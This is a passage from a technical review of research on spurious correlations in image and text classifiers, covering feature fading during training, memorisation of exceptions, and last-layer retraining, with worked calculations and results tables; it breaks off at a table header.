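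They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, for 256 epochs. Before training, they divided all the weights by 32 to imitate the small starting weights that their theory assumes. At intervals they froze the network and ran it on new dominoes with randomly paired digits and photographs. They rescaled the last-layer activations to a common overall size, then fitted two probes to predict the class of the photograph, one with a light penalty on large weights and one without.

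The lightly penalised probe improved quickly at the start of training and peaked at about 45% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Between epochs 64 and 256, its accuracy fell by 8.13 ± 0.80 percentage points. The unpenalised probe lost no accuracy over the same period, but its weights grew to about 50 times the size of the penalised probe's.

The bird calculation has the same pattern, so the photograph's features faded but were not erased. The fading is relative. The activations have the same overall size at every epoch, so the photograph's share falls if its own signal shrinks or if the digit's signal grows. Tsoy and Konstantinov favour the second explanation, but the first is also possible because all their runs used weight decay, which can shrink features that no longer lower the loss. Either way, the fading is a practical problem for someone who wants to reuse the network with few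 labelled examples, because they need a penalty to avoid overfitting, and that penalty makes a faded feature hard to recover.

It is less clear that the network ever learned the photographs. The same architecture and training recipe reached about 90% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, twice the best probe accuracy in the domino run. The early improvement may have come from features learned for the digits that also helped with the photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe the later decline as forgetting the network's initial random features. The experiment therefore shows a network losing useful information that it carried more or less by accident, which is a weaker finding than the loss of a feature it had learned for the task.

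They also varied the two conditions most likely to have produced the effect, the small starting weights and the perfect match between digit and photograph. With starting weights of normal size, the drop was 6.43 ± 2.43 points. They read this as a milder decline, but the range overlaps with the one for small starting weights, so the experiment gives little reason to think that starting small matters much. The perfect match matters far more. The late drop disappeared when each training digit had a 5% chance of not matching its photograph, although the network still relied mainly on digits.

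Exceptions also make up five per cent of Waterbirds. An exception is an example whose digit points to the wrong label, so anything the network can extract from its photograph helps to lower the loss. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, and in that respect the version without a drop resembles them more closely.

Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest three remedies for when a simple shortcut can classify the data. The first is to stop training early. The second is to start from larger weights, which keeps the network closer to its random features. The third is to add normalisation layers, which limit how far one feature can outgrow the rest. They warn that the first two may reduce accuracy on in-distribution data.

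### Boolean features that stay

Qiu and colleagues provide the main opposing evidence. Their inputs are lists of numbers, each +1 or −1. In the standard version, the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers and the spurious feature is the product of four others. These products, called parities, are hard to learn because changing any one factor flips the result, and they get much harder as the number of factors grows. The label always equals the core feature. The spurious feature matches the label with probability λ, which is 0.9 in the main runs.

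A two-layer network with 100 neurons, trained on fresh examples at every step, learned the spurious parity first and for a while based its answers on it. Much later it also learned the core parity, even in runs with λ at 0.99. The delay was longer for simpler spurious features. It hardly changed as λ rose to about 0.8, then increased steeply.

A short calculation explains much of this delay. A network that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, so every example pulls on the weights with a strength of 0.5. After learning the spurious feature at λ = 0.9, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when the features agree and 0.1 when they conflict. The remaining pulls are 0.1 on nine tenths of the examples and 0.9 on one tenth, for an average of

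0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The spurious correlation shrinks the gradient on the core feature to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would otherwise be. This is 64% at λ = 0.8, 36% at λ = 0.9 and only 4% at λ = 0.99, which fits the sharp rise in the delay.

The network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one. At λ = 0.9, a probe could still read the spurious feature after extended training, and the neurons that computed it kept their weights. Adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss did not change this. The two features occupied largely separate groups of neurons. Neurons that had learned the spurious feature early continued to encode it, and the core feature developed in other neurons. Qiu and colleagues found a similar separation when they trained a ResNet-50 on dominoes. A readout fitted to the photograph put substantial weight on 86 neurons, and one fitted to the digit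 put substantial weight on 81, with only five in common.

They explain the persistence through the loss. Suppose that one group of neurons outputs C times the core feature and the other outputs S times the spurious feature. The expected loss, up to a constant factor, is

−λ log φ(C + S) − (1 − λ) log φ(C − S)

where φ converts the output into the probability of the correct label. While C is zero, the best value of S is log(λ/(1 − λ)). Qiu and colleagues state that the best S falls to zero as C grows without limit, and that the spurious feature survives because real training stops long before that. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives a different limit, ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), so their conclusion is stronger than they claim. However confident the core feature makes the network, a little help from the spurious one still lowers the average loss.

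| Agreement λ | Best S before the core feature is learned | Core gradient remaining | Best S when C is very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 96% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 64% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 36% | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4% | 2.30 |

In the case in the top row, the network did lose a feature. With λ at about 0.6, the probe's accuracy on the spurious feature rose early and then declined as the network learned the core feature. The weights of the spurious neurons also shrank, which suggests that the feature faded. The probe would have registered fading as a loss because it used the default penalty of a standard software package. Qiu and colleagues report that changing the penalty usually made little difference, but that is a general remark, not a test of this case.

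This loss is harmless because the feature that faded was the misleading one. But in both this experiment and the domino experiment, the feature that faded had become almost redundant because another feature predicted the label perfectly. The digit made the photograph redundant, and the core parity did the same to a spurious parity that predicted the label only slightly better than chance.

Several features of the Boolean experiments make it easy for a network to keep what matters:

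- The core feature is always right and the spurious one is not, so the core feature never becomes redundant. The domino experiment has it the other way round.
- Fresh data rule out memorisation. The core feature is the only way to get the conflicting examples right.
- The two features use different input numbers, which makes it easier for separate neurons to handle them.

Results were worse when Qiu and colleagues limited the training set to 20,000 examples and reused them. Many runs on the parity task ended with little reliance on the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. They also built a harder domino set, in which the core feature distinguishes cats from dogs, the spurious one distinguishes trucks from cars, and the two agree in 95% of examples. At the end of training, the correlation between the network's answers and the core feature was 0.375,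 compared with 0.70 for a network trained without the spurious correlation. Refitting the readout on balanced data raised it to 0.55, which closed a little over half of the gap. The rest of the gap reflects a weaker representation of the core feature. Because these figures come from the end of training, we can't tell from them whether the representation had ever been better.

### ERM epochs before robust training

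Some training methods start from a network already trained with ERM, so choosing how long to run ERM means choosing a checkpoint. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on ColoredMNIST, a two-class set of coloured handwritten digits. The main version uses the same error rates as their theoretical illustration. Shape, the core feature, indicates the correct class in 75% of training examples, while colour, the spurious feature, does so in 85% on average over two sources. In the test data, colour usually indicates the wrong class, so a network that relies on it scores far below 50%.

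After some epochs of ERM, they switched to an objective designed for robustness. One such objective, IRMv1, adds a penalty when the best readout differs between sources. This should discourage the network from using colour, whose reliability varies between sources. More ERM epochs before the switch led to better final accuracy on the shifted test data. According to their analysis, a strong IRMv1 penalty from the start prevents the network from learning either feature, whereas after enough ERM it strengthens shape and weakens colour. They note that Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou had also found in 2022 that the outcome depends heavily on the number of ERM epochs.

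Longer ERM training helps over this range, and the best checkpoint to start from is not a very early one. However, Chen and colleagues stopped ERM early in their main comparison on this dataset to prevent overfitting. They also remark that ERM "even forgets certain features with longer training epochs". They base this on heat maps of the image regions that most influence the prediction, made on a variant of the dataset with the colour confined to a patch in one corner. Heat maps only show what the network relies on, so a probe might still be able to read the shape.

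Their own method, Feature Augmented Training, is designed to make the network learn more of the useful features before robust training begins. After each round, it separates the training examples the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. In the next round, a new readout attached to the same representation has to do well on whichever group of misclassified examples has the highest loss. The old readout must keep performing well on the examples it already classified correctly, which is meant to preserve the features it uses.

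To compare representations, Chen and colleagues froze them before applying IRMv1. Accuracy on the shifted test data was 59.8% with ERM features and 70.6% with features from their method, Feature Augmented Training, which is close to their best-case reference of 72.0%. Bonsai, the method of Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, trains several networks from new starting points and combines their features. It reached 70.3%. The gap remained in a second version of the data where shape is the better predictor, with 73.8% for ERM, 76.7% for Bonsai and 82.3% for Feature Augmented Training. Even there, ERM had left useful information about shape weakly represented.

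One more round of the new method undid the gain:

| Round | Training accuracy | Old readout's accuracy on examples to be retained | Accuracy on shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

Colour alone would give about 85% on the training data, so judging by its scores, the network seems to have followed colour in the first round, apparently switched to shape in the second, and returned to colour in the third. This is one of the clearest reversals in these experiments, and it happened without any change to the training images.

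This is not an example of ERM forgetting, however, because the grouping of the examples changes from round to round, and the objective changes with it. The accuracies also don't show what happened to shape inside the network. The old readout stopped working, which could mean that the shape feature faded or only that it moved. A probe fitted after the third round would show which happened. Chen and colleagues treat a fall in retained accuracy as a signal to stop and go back to the previous round.

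### Which feature wins as the data grow

The experiments so far vary the length of training or the strength of a correlation. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) instead varied the number of training examples and predicted in advance when a network would switch from one feature to another.

Their theory treats learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images, which the recipient already has, in as few bits as possible. One can first send a rule for predicting the labels and then send corrections wherever the rule is uncertain or wrong. The total cost is

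bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label for corrections

A simple rule takes few bits to describe but may need many corrections, so a more complex rule can take fewer bits in total if there are enough labels. This happens when the number of labels, N, exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the complex rule divided by the bits it saves per label.

In one of their tasks, the label says whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape determines the label exactly, while its colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Predicting from colour leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If the rule for shape took 1,000 more bits to describe than the rule for colour, a network that behaved like an ideal compressor would switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples. The switch would take more data if colour were more reliable. If colour were right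 90% of the time, only 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label would remain, and the network would switch at about 2,130 examples.

The real description lengths are unknown, so Marty and colleagues estimated them from how quickly a network learns each feature. They trained networks on larger and larger sets in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse each network did on the next examples than the final one would have. A feature that takes few examples to learn gets a short description length. They then trained separate networks on the full data and found the training set size at which the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on the other. Across tasks with different noise levels and feature complexities, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas in the theory they switch at a single point.

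More data sometimes led networks away from the core feature. In a second task, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could predict at most 85% of them. They also added a watermark, a column of pixels that identified which of two sources an image came from. Colour was useless alone, but colour and source together gave the label exactly. To use this clue, a network had to learn 50 watermark patterns for each source. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on shape, and with more they switched to the watermark. In-distribution accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the watermark combined with colour predicted those labels better than shape did.

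The account also suggests why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept relying on a simple feature that was only 95% accurate. That feature determined the label for nine examples out of ten and gave no information about the tenth, so a perfect feature would have saved an average of only a tenth of a bit per example. If the perfect feature took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would need 10,000 examples to offset them. Marty and colleagues did not test the theory on those data, and it does not explain why the networks memorised the ambiguous examples instead of learning a perfect feature.

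Each point on Marty and colleagues' curves is a new network, trained from random weights until soon after it stopped improving. The curves therefore show the effect of more data, not more epochs, and no network lost shape when the curve passed from shape to watermark. In a long run, N stays fixed as the epochs accumulate, so the formula gives the same rule throughout. Another pass over the same 1,000 images adds no new exceptions to the network's shortcut, but it does give the network more time to memorise the old ones.

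In the Boolean experiments on fresh data, every step brings new examples, so they cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of more data, and the networks' success in learning the core feature does not carry over to long runs on a fixed set. The domino experiment uses the same training images in every epoch, but in its standard version the digit predicts every training label, so there are no exceptions for the network to memorise.

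## Experiments on memorisation and spurious features

Most real datasets contain exceptions to their spurious features. A network can fit these exceptions by learning the core feature or by memorising the peculiarities of each one. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue that spurious features do most of their harm when the network can memorise the exceptions.

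In their account, the network first learns the spurious feature, which fits most of the training set. The remaining loss then comes largely from the exceptions. If each exception has details that no other example shares, the network can use those details to fit it. As the training loss approaches zero, so does the gradient that would have strengthened the core feature.

### A case with 95 ordinary examples and five exceptions

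Suppose that 95 of 100 training photographs show a bird on its usual background and five do not. The core feature always points to the correct label, while the background points to the wrong one in the five exceptions. With the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights with a strength equal to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. If that probability is p for the ordinary examples and q for the exceptions, the average pulls are

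core feature: (95p + 5q)/100

spurious feature: (95p − 5q)/100

| Stage | p | q | Pull on core feature | Pull on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Background learned | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Five exceptions memorised | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Everything fitted more confidently | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

In the second row, the five exceptions supply half of the pull on the core feature. They also cancel the other examples' pull on the background, so reliance on the background stops growing. Once the network memorises the exceptions, reliance on the background can grow further. This lowers the loss on the other 95 examples as well, and the pull on the core feature drops to a fiftieth of its starting value.

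The core feature has the larger pull in every row, but how fast the network learns a feature also depends on the feature's size. If the background signal is five times as large as the core signal, the same pull changes the network's output 25 times as fast.

Whether the network memorises the exceptions similarly depends on which of two rates is greater. Suppose that the peculiar details of different photographs do not overlap, and let L be their squared length in each photograph, compared with 1 for the core feature. In the second row, the core feature raises an exception's score at a rate of 0.095, and the exception's own details raise it at a rate of 0.95L/100. Memorisation is therefore faster if L is greater than 10, which is twice the number of exceptions. Each additional exception makes the network learn the core feature faster but does not help it memorise the others.

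The pull on the core feature never turns negative, so this mechanism can stall the feature's growth but cannot reverse it. A decline would need something else, such as weight decay that outweighs the small remaining pull. Feature unlearning also occurs on fresh data, so a decline does not require memorisation.

### With and without the means to memorise

Bayat and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data. Each input contained a core feature, which always matched the label, and a spurious feature, which matched it 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. The spurious feature was five times as strong as the core feature. In one version, each input also contained many random numbers unique to that example.

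Without the random numbers, ERM first relied on the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature and ended with near-perfect accuracy on new minority examples. With the random numbers, it fitted every training example but failed on new minority examples. With a second spurious feature added, accuracy on the smallest group was no better than guessing.

They also proved a theorem for linear models trained on very many examples with almost no penalty on the weights. Training accuracy is perfect with or without the random numbers. On new examples, the model follows the core feature if there are no random numbers, but follows the spurious feature if there are enough of them and the spurious feature is strong enough for the model to learn it first.

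In the memorising run, the network never learned to use the core feature, so there was nothing for it to forget. The linear model in the theorem could not lose the feature from its representation, because it receives the feature as an input, so a new readout fitted on balanced data could recover the feature.

Bayat and colleagues also show that memorisation can be harmless. They trained regression models to predict a noisy number from a core input and a set of random inputs until the training loss fell below one millionth. When the random inputs had a standard deviation of 0.0001, the model learned the true relationship, used the random inputs only to fit the leftover noise, and still predicted new data accurately. At 0.001, the random inputs were easier to use, and the model learned the relationship only partly.

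Without random inputs, the model could fit the noisy targets only by distorting its function of the core input, so it predicted badly on new data. This is the only one of their cases in which a model could learn something and then lose it, since it may fit the true relationship early and distort it later. They note that early stopping can usually prevent this. Removing the random inputs that allowed memorisation therefore helped when the labels were clean but hurt when they were noisy.

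### Training with held-out predictions

If memorisation hides a network's failure on the exceptions, predictions from a network that never trained on them should reveal it. Bayat and colleagues use such predictions in memorisation-aware training (MAT). They split the data randomly in half and train one network on each half, in a way that encourages reliance on spurious features. Each network then predicts the labels of the other half, and they calibrate these held-out predictions against the true labels. They train the main network with the logarithm of the calibrated probabilities added to its outputs, and remove this addition at test time.

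In the bird example, suppose the held-out predictions follow the background and give its label a probability of 0.95. The addition then favours the background's label by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Before the main network has learned anything, the pulls already match the second row of the table, with 0.095 on the core feature and zero on the background. An ERM network would need a core signal above 2.94 to outweigh the background signal it has learned. The MAT network has learned no background signal of its own, so even a weak core signal determines its test predictions.

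The network can still memorise the exceptions despite the addition, and if it did, it would again tend to rely on the background. In the controlled experiment, however, MAT generalised almost perfectly even with the random numbers present.

The benchmark tests used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to tell whether a text is toxic. The table gives worst-group accuracy. For comparison, it includes GroupDRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group.

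| Dataset | ERM, group labels for validation | MAT, group labels for validation | ERM, no group labels | MAT, no group labels | GroupDRO, group labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 66.4% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 54.3% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

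MAT improves on ERM in every comparison, though by less than a point on CivilComments without group labels. However, with group labels for validation, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.4%, against 97.3% for ERM. Two other methods did slightly better than MAT in the worst Waterbirds group, at 90.5% and 90.4%.

Bayat and colleagues tested whether MAT works by reducing memorisation. They estimated each training example's self-influence, which is how much the network's confidence in the correct label depends on having trained on that example. Under ERM, self-influence was higher for minority birds than for majority ones. Under MAT, it was lower overall and similar across groups. This fits their explanation, but memorisation would also be less necessary in a network that had learned the core feature for any other reason.

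### How a model memorises an irrelevant background

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, give a mathematical reason to expect held-out errors and memorisation to go together. They analysed two simplified kinds of network: random-feature models, which train only the readout, and neural-tangent-kernel models, which approximate a network whose weights stay close to their starting values. In their analysis, the "spurious" part of an image is unrelated to the label, like the random numbers of Bayat and colleagues and unlike the water behind most waterbirds.

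They train a model until it fits its data exactly, then show it an image that shares only its background with one training image. The output is approximately

output without that training image + γ × held-out error

The held-out error is the training image's label minus the prediction of a model trained without that image. The factor γ, called the feature alignment, measures how similarly the model represents the two images. For example, if the label is 1 and the held-out prediction is 0.2, the held-out error is 0.8. With a γ of 0.25, the background alone then shifts the output by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 towards the label.

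If a model fits its training data exactly, an image's self-influence equals the model's error on that image when it is held out of training. If the model relies on the background, this error is large for a waterbird on land, so adding that image to the training set changes the model more than adding a typical waterbird does.

For the kernel model, γ depends on the activation function and the share of the image that is background. When the background fills half of the image, γ is 0.25 for one tested activation function and 0.004 for another with much stronger high-degree parts. On digits and photographs surrounded by random noise, the second kind of activation reduced memorisation, as predicted. More training images also reduced it while improving test accuracy. Both models have fixed features, so the theory can explain what a readout memorises but not how a representation might lose a core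 feature.

### Label noise and longer training

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, showed why wrong labels favour the spurious feature. Gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. With clean labels, a classifier based on the core feature has nothing to memorise, while one based on the spurious feature must memorise every example where that feature does not match the label. Wrong labels give both classifiers more to memorise, so the core feature loses some of its advantage.

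Consider 1,000 examples, of which ten are exceptions. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the core classifier must memorise 250 examples. The spurious classifier must memorise 247.5 ordinary examples on average, plus the 7.5 exceptions whose labels were not flipped, for a total of 255. A flipped exception agrees with the spurious feature, so that classifier gets it right for free. The core classifier's advantage has shrunk from ten examples to five. In general it is

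n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

where n is the number of examples, γ is now the share in which the spurious feature agrees with the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels. If the core feature itself requires larger weights, this advantage may no longer be enough to make up for them.

Qiao and Low simulated this case with 3,000 irrelevant input numbers that a classifier could use to memorise examples. With clean labels, a classifier trained with ERM still classified new minority examples almost perfectly. This qualifies the result of Bayat and colleagues, because it shows that a classifier that can memorise does not necessarily fail. As Qiao and Low flipped more labels, minority accuracy fell and the classifier relied more on the spurious feature. Adding training data reduced the damage.

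They then trained small image networks on coloured digits. With clean labels, ERM was competitive after 5,000 steps, but it fell well behind IRM as label noise increased. When they flipped a quarter of the labels and extended training to 20,000 steps, ERM and GroupDRO memorised the wrong labels, although GroupDRO had done better than ERM in the shorter run. IRM mostly avoided memorising them. Its penalty can reverse the gradient on an example that the network has begun to fit. By Qiao and Low's formula, with a penalty strength of 100, the reversal begins when the network gives the label a probability barely above 50%.

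The advantage did not carry over to photographs. On a version of Waterbirds divided between two sources, 10% label noise reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 64.6%, and IRM's from 78.5% to 63.3%. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need so few training steps that they have little time to memorise noise. Label noise can also make a network misclassify test examples it previously got right, but a lower final score does not show that the core feature was stronger earlier in training.

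### Early stopping and regularisation

Even if memorisation prevents a network from learning the core feature, the bird calculation suggests that stopping before it happens would not help with plain ERM. Just before the network memorises the exceptions, it follows the background and gets nearly all of them wrong. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds run likewise did badly in the worst group after one epoch and improved with further training. Stopping early preserves the pressure to learn the core feature, but it also ends the training that could have acted on that pressure.

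The case for early stopping is stronger when training gives extra weight to minority examples. In a small demonstration by Bayat and colleagues, reweighting the examples changed the path a linear classifier took during training, but with enough training the classifier still reached the same solution as ERM. Adding an offset to the outputs, as MAT does, changed the solution. Bayat and colleagues note that GroupDRO often needs early stopping or unusually strong regularisation to keep its advantage, which is consistent with its decline in Qiao and Low's longer run.

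Regularisation can also make plain ERM worse. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature and noise. When there are more examples than weights, a model trained without a penalty does not, on average, rely on the spurious feature, but adding a penalty on squared weights creates some reliance.

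Suppose that one core and one spurious feature, both of variance 1, have a correlation of 0.9, and that the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength τ, the best weights are

core: (1 + τ − 0.81)/((1 + τ)² − 0.81)

spurious: 0.9τ/((1 + τ)² − 0.81)

With no penalty, the two weights are 1 and 0. With τ = 0.1, they are about 0.73 and 0.23, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning regularisation on ordinary validation data can therefore increase this reliance even when memorisation is unnecessary.

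### Neurons that memorise individual examples

Other researchers have tried to remove memorisation from networks directly. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off the one to three channels with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups but only about 2 in the majority groups. Test accuracy in the minority groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels helped the network fit particular training images.

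Memorisation explains only part of this network's failure, though. The network correctly classified 48% of the landbirds on water in the training set and 36% of those in the test set. The 12-point gap is a rough measure of memorisation, but the network had failed to fit more than half of the training images in that group, through memorisation or otherwise.

You et al. also fine-tuned networks to produce similar representations with and without the most critical channels. With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose by 17 points on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA. The fine-tuning also changed the loss, so the gains may not come entirely from reduced memorisation.

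Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) test this more directly in *FairDropout*. For each of 100 blond men in the CelebA training set, they found the neurons whose removal would change the network's prediction for that man while preserving its other predictions. Switching off the neurons found for one man improved worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75% of cases. So some of the neurons the network used to fit these men were harming its predictions for others.

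Their method, FairDropout, prepares for this removal during training. In one layer, all examples share some of the neurons, and each example also uses its own fixed random selection of the rest. At test time, only the shared neurons remain active. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy levelled off at around 45% with all neurons active and at around 80% with only the shared ones. Both figures come from the same trained network, so the shared neurons carried enough information about hair colour for the higher score.

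The benefit was smaller when ERM was better tuned, at 75.6% against ERM's 69.1% on CelebA and 77.8% against 57.6% on Waterbirds. When Nanfack and Belilovsky reduced the shared group from half of the layer to a fifth, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 56% to 72%. This is some evidence that less capacity can help, although the change was to one layer and not to the size of the whole network.

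In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looked for memorisation without identifying neurons. Blurring the training images changed a fully trained Waterbirds network's predictions for about 70% of minority images, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of images in the two majority groups. Kumar attributes the difference to memorisation. However, blurring also removes fine details of the bird while leaving the background recognisable, so it could change a prediction based on a beak as easily as one based on a memorised detail such as a stray branch. The network also classified 57% and 78% of the test images in the two minority groups correctly, and it could not have memorised these because it was not trained on them.

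In a single run, retraining with more weight on the fragile images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Preliminary checks suggested that blurring separates the groups less well at earlier checkpoints, as expected if the network fits the exceptions late in training.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) estimated memorisation from each example's loss, averaged over all epochs. It scored each example's core and spurious parts separately and used the scores to select a tenth of the Waterbirds training set. Plain ERM trained on this subset reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% when trained on the full set. The improvement probably came from balance, since a random subset with equal groups did about as well, at 92.7%. It did not come from making memorisation harder, because a network can memorise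 480 images more easily than 4,800.

Fazla and Hashemi also recorded a ResNet-50's outputs throughout ordinary training for whole photographs of landbirds on land, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The response to backgrounds settled much sooner than the response to birds. Because the background already gives the right answer in these photographs, the bird is redundant and the response to it would be most likely to fade, but they report only that the network learned the bird more slowly.

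## Probes of classifiers trained on photographs and text

If a classifier still represents a core feature that it underuses, retraining only its last layer should correct its errors. Several groups have tested this on standard image and text classifiers.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this procedure:

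1. Train a network with ERM on the usual training set, including its spurious correlation.
2. Discard the readout and freeze all the other weights.
3. Run a small set of held-out examples through the frozen network and record the activations. This set has equal numbers from every group, so the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Rescale each activation to the same spread, then fit a new linear readout with a penalty on large weights. Repeat this on ten balanced subsets and average the results.
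5. Compare the worst-group accuracy of the old and new readouts on test data.

Training ran for 100 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 5 on the two text datasets, without early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with GroupDRO for comparison.

| Dataset | ERM, original readout | ERM, new readout | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
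| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The representation is the same in the first two columns, so the whole gain comes from the readout, but average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. This is the strongest evidence from before 2025 that fully trained networks keep core features but give them little weight.

A second test supported the same conclusion. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a Waterbirds network on the same birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. They also found that the network's score for a photograph is roughly its score for the bird alone plus its score for the background alone. For example, if a duck adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1, which gives the wrong answer. Halving the weight on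 the background raises the total to +0.5, which gives the right one.

Waterbirds is a weak test of what ERM learns because the network starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A new readout on the pretrained network scored 88.7% in the worst group, even though the network had not been trained on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, the new readout reached only 53.9%. CelebA is more informative because the pretrained network scored 73.1% without further training, while a network trained on CelebA from random weights scored 85.0%.

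They also trained networks from random weights for 500 epochs on dominoes, with a digit as the spurious feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of examples, a new readout recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched the label and the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck, the new readout did no better than one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's domino experiment, where a few exceptions were enough to prevent the late drop.

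The exceptions matter less when the network is pretrained. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from ERM training, then fitted a new readout on balanced training images that included them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The CelebA result was better than the 80.7% they got when the network had already trained on the minority images. The network's activations for minority images it had seen differed from those for new ones, as they would if it had memorised the seen images, so a readout fitted to the seen images transferred badly.

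Refitting only the readout can change a network's behavior much less than training the whole network. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, an ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new readout to images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Robust training, architecture and pretraining

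If ERM already produces a good representation, methods such as GroupDRO may only be improving the readout. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by refitting the readouts of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.9% in the worst group and GroupDRO with early stopping 90.7%. After refitting, ERM scored 91.1% and GroupDRO 89.9%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. The best GroupDRO networks gained nothing from a new readout, which suggests their original readouts were already close to optimal.

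The choice of network made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy with a new readout rose almost linearly with average accuracy, for both convolutional networks and transformers. The best network, a large convolutional one pretrained on a bigger image collection, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Pretraining raised a ResNet-50's score from 56% to 94% on Waterbirds, but only from 86% to 88% on CelebA. The near-linear relationship was found across different networks, so it does not imply that the checkpoint with the best average accuracy in a single run has the best representation.

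For text, the same group measured how decodable the core and spurious features were before and after training. In BERT, a pretrained language network, worst-group decodability of the core feature in MultiNLI rose from 37.4% to 73.8%. Decodability of the spurious feature, the presence of negation words, rose from 69.9% to 83.6%. On CelebA, by contrast, gender became less decodable in many networks after training. Gender was the spurious feature there, and the networks had acquired it during pretraining on another task.

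Very strong weight decay could make a network lose its core feature. On MultiNLI, a decay strength of 3 lowered the core feature's decodability from 73.8% without decay to 66.0%, and raised that of negation words from 83.6% to 94.4%. At a strength of 10, the core feature's decodability was 39.9%, barely higher than before training. These strengths are 30,000 and 100,000 times the 0.0001 that Izmailov and colleagues normally used, so the result shows that the core feature is more fragile than negation words but does not imply that ordinary training has this effect.

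### What refitting reveals about training length

Izmailov and colleagues compared checkpoints, which Kirichenko and colleagues did not do, by refitting the readout at successive epochs of ERM. On every dataset, worst-group accuracy with the new readout was close to its best within five epochs and then stayed roughly level, even where worst-group accuracy with the network's own readout was falling. Their standard runs lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 10 or 20 on the other datasets.

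Training methods that give extra weight to minority examples or rare classes show the contrast more sharply, because their own accuracy often collapses late in a run. For several of these methods, Izmailov and colleagues tested both an early-stopped checkpoint and the last one:

| Dataset and method | Early checkpoint, own readout | Last checkpoint, own readout | Early checkpoint, new readout | Last checkpoint, new readout |
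|---|---|---|---|---|
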